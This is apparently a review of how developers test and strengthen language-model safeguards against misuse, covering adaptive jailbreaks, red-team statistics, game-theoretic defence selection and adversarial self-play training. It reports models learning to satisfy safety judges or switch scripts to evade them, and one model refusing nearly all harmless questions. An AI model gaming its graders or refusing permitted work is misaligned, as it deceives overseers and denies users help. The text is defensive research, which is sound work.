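The strict filter hardly hinders experts, and it blocks 200 more honest requests per attack. A developer that had to pick one setting for the worst case would therefore choose the loose filter. The strict one has the lower average loss if more than 40% of attacks come from beginners. If the blocked honest requests were not counted, the strict filter would look better against both experts and beginners.

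The developer also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong answer, or one that a beginner cannot use, so counting every case of compliance as a full success overstates the harm.

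A red team that doesn't try hard makes every defence look good. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, drop those who do much worse than their peers, and hire nobody who owns shares in the developer. They would also run a public bounty programme that pays only for successes. The testers need at least the information and resources of the attackers they stand in for, including money to buy attacks that others have found. It is hard to give testers as much information as the best-informed attackers have. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), even the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests most leading models, receives no information about how their developers train them. An attacker inside one of those companies might know a lot more.

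### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and the worst case

The refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra is an average over attacks the company chose. An attacker who studies the defence and changes his method until something works will usually succeed more often than those attacks did on average. The best attack anyone could find may succeed more often still, and nobody knows its success rate. A payoff table for a capable attacker needs an adaptive attacker's success rate, and a minimax guarantee strictly needs the worst case, which is the success rate of the best attack.

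Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed tests suggest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. One defence, trained on known attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Another relied on a check that was meant to be secret from attackers. It failed 76% of the time against an automated search with no information about the check, and 95% of the time when the search had full details.

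More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. In the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare people with software, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the people succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. That is still the relevant count for a developer, because one successful attacker can be enough to cause harm.

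Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because the AI models that usually grade such tests can be fooled. They mostly tested each defence on its own, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Their success rates therefore belong in the column for well-resourced experts. They still see some value in filters, which stop some unskilled attackers. But many of the attacks that got through looked harmless, so a filter could catch them only by blocking many more honest requests.

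Fixed test sets are also weak because their requests don't resemble real ones. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two of the most widely used sets and found them full of openly incriminating wording that few real attackers would use. They reworded the requests while keeping the harmful intent and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from about 4% to 88% on one set and from about 11% to 79% on the other. An AI model graded the answers, so the exact figures may be inexact, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise. The models had apparently learned to refuse alarming wording more reliably than harmful intent.

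Fixed sets are still useful for catching old weaknesses. In May 2026, testers found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time. A routine test against known attacks would have caught this before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes combining offline tests with continuing attacks by internal and external testers, and fixing whatever they find.

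No amount of testing can set an upper bound on attackers' worst-case success rate. If the best attack that a red team finds works 60% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least 60%. If the team finds nothing, the worst-case rate could still be anything. In July 2026, the same testers attacked four leading models under identical conditions. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but didn't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the second pair is harder to break, and it gives a useful estimate of the cost of breaking the first pair. It doesn't show that the second pair would withstand an attacker with a larger budget.

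Past experience gives little reason to treat a failed search as proof of safety. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's tests of models released up to October 2025. It states that the institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it tested.

### How much a clean record proves

If a red team makes 300 attempts and each independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1−p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence, 300 failures in 300 attempts are compatible with any true success rate up to about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

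| Failed test attempts | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

After n failed attacks in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/n. Far more tests are needed when a single success would be catastrophic. To be 95% confident that future attackers have at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the developer needs about 58 times as many failed tests as there will be future attempts. Attempts can be numerous because they are easy to automate. The New York Times describes a demonstration in which the British red team used software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until one worked.

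The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of the 520 requests in one popular test set were near-copies of another request. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with 94% in an equally large set of school mathematics problems. Suppose the 300 failed attempts consist of 30 groups of ten near-copies, and the copies in a group always succeed or fail together. The developer then has only as much evidence as 30 independent attempts would provide, so the highest plausible success rate is 9.5%. The same is true if 30 testers make ten attempts each and success depends entirely on the tester's skill.

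Dependence among real attackers can instead change how successes are distributed without changing their average number. A success rate of 1% might mean that every attempt independently has a 1% chance, or that one attacker in a hundred knows a method that always works and the others never succeed. In the first case, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, a randomly chosen attacker has only a 1% chance, but one who knows the method succeeds all 100 times and can also pass it on. For fraud, where losses add up, the developer may not care much which case is true. The difference matters more for severe harm, because the developer may be able to find and stop a single source.

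Finally, the calculation applies only to attempts like those in the test, against the safeguards in place at the time, and both change after release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The old success rate no longer applied, and the outside testers had no new one.

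### When a number in the table is wrong

Mistakes about severity can matter as much as mistakes about success rates. In the two-route example, suppose the table puts the harm from a success on route A at 10 when it is actually 20. The minimax split for the wrong table, x = 5/7, then gives an expected loss of 5.71 if the attacker chooses route A. With the right table, the developer would have set 20(1−x) = 4x, which gives x = 5/6 and a worst expected loss of 3.33.

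| | Worst loss if the harm is 10 | Worst loss if the harm is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for 10 (x = 5/7) | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| Plan for 20 (x = 5/6) | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The developer loses 2.38 by underestimating the harm but only 0.48 by overestimating it. A developer that considers both harm estimates plausible therefore has a reason to plan for the higher one. But a team that doubles every estimate to be safe ends up with the same split as before.

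A general result bounds the damage from such errors. If every payoff in an estimated game is within τ of the truth, neither player can gain more than 2τ by leaving the equilibrium of the estimated game. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that this bound is often far too pessimistic, because one bad estimate determines it even if that estimate hardly matters.

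The two-route example shows the difference. Suppose the reviewer can check for only one danger, the attacker is a saboteur, and both sides use the table that wrongly puts severe harm at 10. The reviewer then checks for severe harm 5/7 of the time, and the attacker chooses it 2/7 of the time. If the true harm is 20, the developer loses 3.67 on average. The attacker could raise this loss to 5.71 by always choosing severe harm, a gain of 2.04. The general bound on this gain is 20, because one payoff is wrong by 10.

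Lanier and colleagues weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy it affects. The wrong payoff matters only when the reviewer checks for fraud, which happens 2/7 of the time. The weighted error is therefore 10 × 2/7 = 2.86, and the bound falls to twice that, 5.71. Their sharpest bound also accounts for the direction of each error. The attacker undervalues severe harm by 2.86, but he also undervalues his current mixture by 0.82, because it includes some severe harm. The bound is the difference, 2.04, which is exactly what he stands to gain.

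In 240 computed examples, this sharpest bound was on average a quarter of the general one. Calculating it requires the true payoffs, so it is a tool for studying estimation methods. A developer can instead use another bound from the same work, which assumes that every unmeasured payoff is the best possible one for the player who might switch. In practice, this means assuming that any listed attack that nobody has tried against the chosen defence would always succeed.

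### Adding attacks and defences one at a time

An attack that is missing from the table can do more damage than a wrong number. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, the study of games whose payoffs come from tests or simulations, has a standard way to look for missing strategies, called double oracle:

1. Measure how each attack on a short list does against each defence on another short list.
2. Solve this small game for both sides' equilibrium strategies.
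3. Search for a new attack that does better against the developer's strategy, and a new defence that does better against the attacker's.
4. Add them to the lists and repeat, until neither search finds an improvement.

In the two-route example, suppose the lists start with a reviewer who always checks for severe harm and an attacker who only attempts severe harm. The developer loses nothing. The search then finds fraud, which raises the developer's loss to 4, so the developer adds the option of checking for fraud. Solving the larger game again gives x = 5/7, with a loss of 2.86.

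Now the red team finds a disguised form of severe harm, which a reviewer checking for severe harm catches only half the time. At x = 5/7, the developer's loss from this attack is 10 × (1 − 5/14) = 6.43. With the defences on the list, the developer does best by checking for severe harm every time, which gives a loss of 5. It then trains its reviewers to recognise the disguise and adds the improved check to the list. The solution returns to x = 5/7 and the loss to 2.86.

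Old attacks stay in the table, so a new defence has to work against them too. This avoids the problem Hamm and Mehra had with their digit-recognition models, which could resist the latest attack but fail against others.

The loop ends when the searches find no better attack, so its result depends on how good the searches are. In step 3, the developer can use people, automated search or a model that it trains to attack. If none of them finds a better attack, the developer knows only that its defence is close to the best one against the attacks on its list.

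Measurement is the expensive part. A computer solves the small game in milliseconds, but with ten defences and twenty attacks there are 200 pairs to test, and at seven hours of expert time each, that is 1,400 hours. Lanier and colleagues prove that many of these tests are unnecessary. What matters is how every defence does against the attacks that the attacker uses in equilibrium, and how every attack does against the defences that the developer uses. If the equilibrium uses s defences out of n and t attacks out of m, the number of pairs to test is

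n·t + m·s − s·t.

With two defences and three attacks in use, the red team has to test 64 pairs instead of 200, and testing those 64 takes 448 hours. Errors in the other 136 payoffs cannot give either side a reason to switch to another defence or attack on the lists.

The developer doesn't know in advance which strategies the equilibrium will use. Lanier and colleagues therefore train a model on the measured payoffs and use it to predict the rest. They solve many plausible versions of the game, then measure the pair of strategies with the best combination of heavy use in those solutions and uncertainty in its predicted payoff. They also need to measure a random pair now and then, because the model can give similar predictions for two strategies with very different payoffs, and relying only on the predictions might never reveal the difference.

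They tested the method by measuring 5% of the table in each of 12 rounds. On one artificial game, the most that either player could gain by switching strategies was 2.4% of the payoff range, compared with 9.1% for the best competing method and 11.3% for measuring random pairs of strategies. Measuring the full table every time gave 3.6%, which was not significantly different, but took three times as many simulations. On a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, the method again beat its competitors, but measuring the full table was clearly better, at 4.5% against the method's 8.2%. The equilibrium of that game uses 12 of the 21 strategies on each side, so 82% of the payoffs matter and few measurements can be skipped.

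The method also did best at the smallest budgets on two simulations of computer networks. In one, the machines are AI agents that an attacker can subvert by planting instructions in what they read. But both tests gave each side a fixed list of only six or seven strategies, and the researchers supplied most of the payoffs in advance. They measured success against the same lists, so the results don't show how the chosen defences would do against an attack nobody had thought of.

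The rule about which attack-defence pairs to test may be the most useful part for a developer. Red teams often concentrate on the newest attack and the newest defence. Under the rule, they would instead test every known attack against the defence the company intends to release, and test the rejected defences against the attacks the company worries about most.

### From effort to expected harm

Because testers so often succeed eventually, many red teams now report how long it took them. In UK AISI's tests, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the biology safeguards of one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past those of a system released six months later required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort.

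The time needed to break a model varies widely, even between recent models. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biology requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among current models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. UK AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much each company invests in its defences. More capable models were barely more resistant, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. A developer therefore has to measure each route separately and cannot assume that its next model will be safer because it is more capable.

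Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking, and one team's seven hours is a single observation. Attackers also improve, so a defence that takes seven hours to break this year may take one hour next year. And a developer can't tell from the figure alone whether seven hours is enough to deter anyone.

Clymer and colleagues answer that question with a misuse safety case, a structured argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk below a stated level. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of requests that such a person would need a model to answer. Each red-team member then tries to get answers, which produces a curve of requests answered against time spent. Red-team members keep their accounts throughout, but each time the system would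 have banned one, the developer adds to the time spent however long it takes to get a new account, as measured by a separate team.

The next step is to turn the curves into harm. Let Q be the number of requests per week that a novice would make to a model without safeguards, and E(r) the number of weeks he needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. Work that would have taken r/Q weeks now takes r/Q + E(r), and his chance of success at that later point is the same:

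p(safeguarded, r/Q + E(r)) = p(unprotected, r/Q).

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from one success, times the chance of success averaged over the lengths of time novices are willing to spend. Subtracting the harm expected without any AI model gives the harm the model adds.

Suppose 20 novices a year make a serious attempt and spend an average of eight weeks on it. Each week of work adds 0.2 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without AI and 1 point with an unprotected model. These numbers are again invented.

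| | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 0.32 | – |
| Unprotected model | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Evading the safeguards takes one working day, once | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Every week of work needs another week of evasion | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Every week of work needs four more weeks of evasion | 0.32 | 0 |

A jailbreak that takes a day to find and then works for good removes almost all the benefit of the safeguards against an attacker who has eight weeks. So the rise in expert time from ten minutes to seven hours would matter little if a novice could work as fast as the expert. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but that doesn't help if the novice can copy the expert's work. The developer therefore needs obstacles that keep recurring, which is why Clymer and colleagues' example includes account bans and daily updates that close newly discovered gaps.

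They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and that the numbers in such a model are highly uncertain. For example, doubling the estimated number of attempts doubles the estimated harm. They deal with this by choosing pessimistic values for every doubtful figure, though they warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms. The model also covers only harm from novices. To complete the payoff table, the developer has to repeat the estimate for more skilled attackers, who may be at least as strong as the red team, and add the burden on honest users.

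One false assumption is that attempts are independent, since a published jailbreak helps every novice at once. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards while some attempts are already under way. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices need a long time to cause large-scale harm even with a model's help. The developer in their example keeps red-teaming after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act before the risk passed that level.

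The argument fails for harms that need only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. A fraudster may need only one convincing message, and the developer would not have a month to react. For that route, the success rate per attempt is a better guide than the hours an expert needs.

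## Training a model against a learned attacker

A developer can also combine red-teaming and repair by training one language model to write attacks while training another to withstand them. In each round, the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make the defender respond badly. The defender replies, and a third model, the judge, rates the result. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely, then adjusts both the attacker and the defender.

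Some researchers support this method with theorems about the prompt game, where an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful answer scores up to 1.

### What Nash equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues call their version Self-RedTeam. They prove that if the prompt game is in Nash equilibrium, the model answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

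1. Suppose that in equilibrium the model answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would push the model's score down to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the model scores −1 in equilibrium.
3. If the model refused everything instead, it would score 0.
4. The model would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible in equilibrium.

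The third step assumes that a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt, but the proof works as long as a refusal always scores higher than an unsafe answer.

The second step is weaker because it assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a model whose answers vary, the argument shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0.

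Either a doctor or a poisoner might ask a dual-use question about how a pesticide affects the human body. Suppose the best safe answer scores 1, an unsafe answer scores −1, and the model gives each half the time. Its average score is 0, the same as for refusing a plainly harmful prompt, so the attacker gains nothing by asking the pesticide question instead. The question can therefore stay off-path, like the alarming-sounding prompt in the earlier example, and Nash equilibrium permits the unsafe answers.

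More generally, if the best safe answer scores h and an unsafe one scores −k, the model can answer a prompt unsafely up to h/(h+k) of the time. Raising k from 1 to 99 cuts the limit for the pesticide question from 50% to 1%. If a prompt has no useful safe answer, h is 0, so the model can never answer it unsafely.

### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap in MAGIC by requiring subgame perfection, under which the model's reply must be the best one available for each prompt. If the model randomises among several answers, each must therefore have the top score. That score is never negative, because the model can always refuse and a refusal scores at least 0. Unsafe answers score below 0, so the model never gives one. The proof uses no assumption about the attacker's aims, so it also holds in general-sum games.

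Wen and colleagues state the theorem only for safety, but the same step rules out useless refusals. Refusing the pesticide question scores 0 when the model could have scored 1, so it is not a best reply.

Nash equilibrium permits such refusals, as *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows with two extreme equilibria. In the first, the model refuses everything, and the attacker sends only harmful prompts, for which no safe answer scores above 0. The model can't improve on refusing these prompts, and the attacker can't push a refusing model's score below 0. In the second, an ideal model gives the best possible answer to every prompt. The attacker again sends only harmful prompts, because any other prompt would give the model a positive score.

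| The model's rule for the two prompts | Score on a plainly harmful prompt | Average on the pesticide question | Nash equilibrium? | Subgame perfect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Refuse the first, answer the second unsafely half the time | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Refuse the first, always answer the second well | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse the first, answer the second unsafely 60% of the time | 0 | −0.2 | No | No |

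In all three Nash equilibria, the attacker sends only the harmful prompt and the model scores 0. A developer who saw only this score could not tell a useless model from an ideal one.

Training can avoid the always-refuse equilibrium by limiting what the attacker may send. In Self-RedTeam, half of the attacker's requests are harmless, and the attacker earns a bonus for preserving their intent. Liu and colleagues included the harmless requests so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Harmless prompts are then on the path of play, which gives the model a reason to answer them well.

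Self-RedTeam and MAGIC reward the defending model in much the same way. It gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful answer, and another for refusing or answering when it should. If both amounts are 1, the totals are:

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything averages 1 and an ideal model averages 2. But with these weights, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores the same as a refusal. To break this tie, the developer has to weight harm more heavily than refusals.

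### One network or two

Self-RedTeam uses a single network as both attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker. When an attack fails, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attacking prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, training makes the prompt more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. Both adjustments change the same parameters, so improving one role can damage the other, and the network may settle on attacks it can already handle.

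The argument shows that the two roles can interfere, but it doesn't establish by how much. An attacker with its own network would also learn to avoid prompts that fail. Liu and colleagues reduce the interference by normalising the training signal separately for each role, which they found critical for getting one network to learn both. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing a network for a different reason, arguing that one which can write harmful attacks when suitably instructed is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

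La Malfa and colleagues tested their argument by building an alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original network and trains a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, at most about 3% of the network in these experiments. They compared the two methods on openly available Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies gave substantial harmful help.

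| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B | Success, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared network | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Shared network | 17% | 18% |
| Shared network | Separate adapter | 6% | 6% |

The first two rows are good evidence that separate adapters produced stronger attackers, because both attackers faced the same model. In the last two rows, each attacker faces a defender from the other training method (cross-play). La Malfa and colleagues conclude from these rows that the shared-network defender is also more permissive. That is harder to establish, because both the attacker and the defender change between the two rows, so the stronger attacker could account for the whole difference.

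Benchmark results suggest that separate adapters help small models most. The 3B model with separate adapters did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of how models handle harmful requests. At 7B, each method did better on three measures, and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven. Adapter training was unstable at times, and some models collapsed into writing rows of exclamation marks.

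### An attacker with its own aims

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC make the game zero-sum, apart from small bonuses for following the rules. Paulus and colleagues object that an attacker in such a game can win by making the model produce gibberish. If gibberish is easy to provoke, the attacker gains little by learning anything harder, and the defending model gets little training against realistic attacks.

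Their method, AdvGame, instead gives the attacker the goal of making the model comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. The model's own goal is to comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones well, by giving safe information on a neighbouring topic. A rewritten prompt that changes the original meaning automatically loses to one that keeps it.

The experiments don't isolate the benefit of this change, because the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam also used separate networks for the two players. That version cut the success rate of one set of attacks to 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam.

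AdvGame also comes with a claim that its equilibrium is unique. Like the other methods, it penalises a player for moving away from its starting model, in proportion to a constant β. If a player could set every probability freely, its best strategy would give each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(R/β),

where R is the expected reward for that response. This is the quantal response formula with λ = 1/β, weighted by the starting model's habits. The formula gives each player exactly one best strategy, and Paulus and colleagues conclude that there is only one Nash equilibrium.

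The penalty works similarly to trembles. Every prompt the starting attacker might write keeps some probability, so none is off-path, but unsafe answers also keep some probability. Suppose the starting model answers the pesticide question unsafely half the time and perfectly otherwise. The trained model would still answer unsafely 12% of the time with β = 1, and about twice in a billion answers with β = 0.1.

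In practice, a training run samples a limited number of prompts and may miss the rarest ones. The uniqueness argument also assumes the model's reply can depend on the original request, but the model receives only the rewritten prompt. If both a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the pesticide question, the best reply depends on how often each does, and so on the attacker's strategy. The equilibrium may still be unique in such cases, but this argument doesn't prove it.

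### What the training achieved

The latest of the five methods comes from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers. The method uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to the same request and rewards each one for beating the group's average. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this purpose.

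| Method | Networks | Order of training | What the judge provides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-RedTeam | One | Both roles together | Labels for harm and refusal |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | One frozen network, two adapters | Both roles, with separate updates | Labels for harm and refusal |
| MAGIC | Two | In turns | Labels for harm and refusal |
| AdvGame | Two | Both players together | The better of two responses |
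| Microsoft's GRPO method | Two | Attacker first, then in turns | Several scores from 0 to 1 |

All five teams trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests, some of which are harmful and some of which only look harmful. The first three columns of figures give the success rate of the harmful requests.

| Team | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After the team's own method | Harmless requests answered after own method |
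| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – | 97.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 98.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% | – | 21.2% | 88.8% |

The original model is the same in every row, yet its measured failure rate ranges from 69.6% to 89.7%. The teams used different judges and test settings, so comparisons are reliable only within a row. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their method with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame using figures copied from Paulus and colleagues. That ranking is doubtful because the two teams used different judges.

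Liu and colleagues report that training the larger Qwen2.5-14B against an adapting attacker cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks gave a rate of 50.5%, so the adapting attacker did help. But attacks that adapt over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

Liu and colleagues also mixed in some of the model's own earlier answers to ordinary requests, to keep it useful in conversation. Without these answers, the success rate on WildJailbreak dropped further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on a standard test of how often a judge prefers its answers to GPT-4o's fell from 36.9% before training to 21.0%.

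MAGIC first trains its attacker on 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary model mostly refuses to write attacks. Its 7B defender remained vulnerable to multi-message attacks. For 85.4% of harmful requests, at least one of ten such attacks succeeded, down from 94.9%. The success rate of individual attacks fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. If each attack had an independent 43.0% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.6% of the time, so the model must have resisted some requests much more consistently than others.

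AdvGame did better against attacks aimed directly at the trained model. Two automated methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8%. Paulus and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of AdvGame | Attack success on WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 16.6% |
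| Judge scores each response separately | 30.8% |
| Newest models generate the practice examples, not a running average of recent versions | 49.5% |

Training the attacker roughly halved the attack success rate. Changing how the judge compared responses and averaging recent models made a larger difference, though neither is related to the equilibrium theory. On another benchmark, HarmBench, training the attacker barely lowered the rate, from 5.1% to 4.7%.

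Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker before pairing it with the defender. If both begin untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Their 7B defender complied with 31.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests after training against a 7B attacker and 21.2% after training against a 14B one. Training against the 14B attacker also reduced the share of harmless requests the defender answered, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

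They repeated some runs with three random seeds, which showed how much chance affects the results. With the full method, the success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Without the attacker's head start, it averaged 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. A ten-point gap between two single runs may therefore be due to chance.

### Missing evidence of convergence

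None of the five studies shows that training reaches an equilibrium. The theorems describe what a model would do at equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say that theirs doesn't guarantee convergence. If each player responds only to the other's latest strategy, they can cycle without ever settling. In the two-route example, a reviewer who checks only for severe harm drives the attacker to fraud. The reviewer then checks only for fraud, and the attacker goes back to severe harm.

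The benchmark results show that the trained models have not reached the theorem's equilibrium, in which a model never gives an unsafe answer to a prompt whose best safe answer scores 0. Liu and colleagues' 14B model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests.

A plateau in scores during training shows only that this attacker, with this training method, has stopped finding improvements. Researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of equilibrium. Wen and colleagues, for example, tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, the defenders caught up, and the results then levelled off, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium.

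Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the plateau in their attacker's reward more cautiously. They stop training there because they expect further training to improve neither player and fear that the defender will overfit to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. If the players were in equilibrium, neither would gain by changing its strategy, so overfitting would not be a reason to stop.

A developer can look for better attacks by freezing the trained model and training new attackers against it, using different starting models and training methods. As with other red-teaming, the best attack found gives only a lower bound on the model's exploitability.

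### How the judge sets the payoffs

In these games, "safe" means whatever the judge labels safe. Even in perfect equilibrium, a model may still cause kinds of harm that the judge misses, and the model learns to avoid harmless answers that the judge labels harmful.

Wen and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. They measured how often models complied with plain harmful requests from HarmBench, first using Qwen3Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, as the judge, and then using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

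| Qwen2.5-7B | Success rate judged by Qwen3Guard | Success rate judged by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| After Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| After MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges' results are close for the original model but far apart for the trained ones. The two tests also used different software, which may explain part of the difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models had learned to satisfy safety classifiers in particular. MAGIC trained with Qwen3Guard as its judge, and Self-RedTeam with a similar classifier, WildGuard.

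Liu and colleagues offer evidence against this worry. They trained a model with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than a model trained and tested with WildGuard. They also found improvements when unrelated judges scored adaptive attacks. These results are decent evidence that the gains are partly real, but they don't show that the gains are as large as those measured by the training judge.

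The scoring formula also affects which safe answers a model prefers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge rates a reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for matching the request, for harmful content and for detail. The attacker's reward is

match × (harm + detail) / 200,

and the defending model receives 1 minus this amount. A detailed, on-topic reply with no harmful content could earn the attacker 10 × (0 + 10) / 200 = 0.5, so the defender would get 0.5 for it and 1 for a bare refusal. AdvGame's judge would favour the informative reply if it deflected the request well.

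Models can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defending model zero reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because it could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages.

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard mostly ignore severity. In the two-route example, the developer loses 10 if the attacker succeeds by route A and 4 if the attacker succeeds by route B, but a judge that labels both simply as harmful penalises them equally. Training with such a judge minimises the number of harmful answers, which may not minimise the harm. A developer that cares more about biological weapons than insults has to include the difference in the rewards or train more on the more dangerous requests.

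### Testing for over-refusal

A model with a low attack success rate may also refuse too many harmless questions. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, an earlier safety method, on a Llama model. The method almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, so the model was close to the always-refuse equilibrium.

A single test of harmless requests can miss a model's tendency to refuse them. Wen and colleagues trained one model on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. It answered 99.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which can sound dangerous, such as one about killing a computer process. But it answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which are structured like attacks. Attacks succeeded against this model 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full MAGIC method, so a developer that checked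 only attacks and XSTest would have wrongly preferred it.

AdvGame had a similar problem on a Llama model. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while its XSTest result rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Other models do worse on XSTest than on WildJailbreak. When Wen and colleagues trained a defender against a frozen attacker, it answered 91.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and 81.2% of the XSTest questions.

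The Self-RedTeam model trained without ordinary conversations became much worse at conversation, but it still answered over 95% of the harmless requests in both tests. A developer therefore needs to measure the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

### Testing for attacker collapse

An attacker may find one method that works and stop exploring. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 listed tactics. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender kept adapting, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Only about 60% of the rewrites by the attacker facing the fixed model kept the meaning of the original requests. A defender can learn very little from such an attacker, even if its attacks often succeed.

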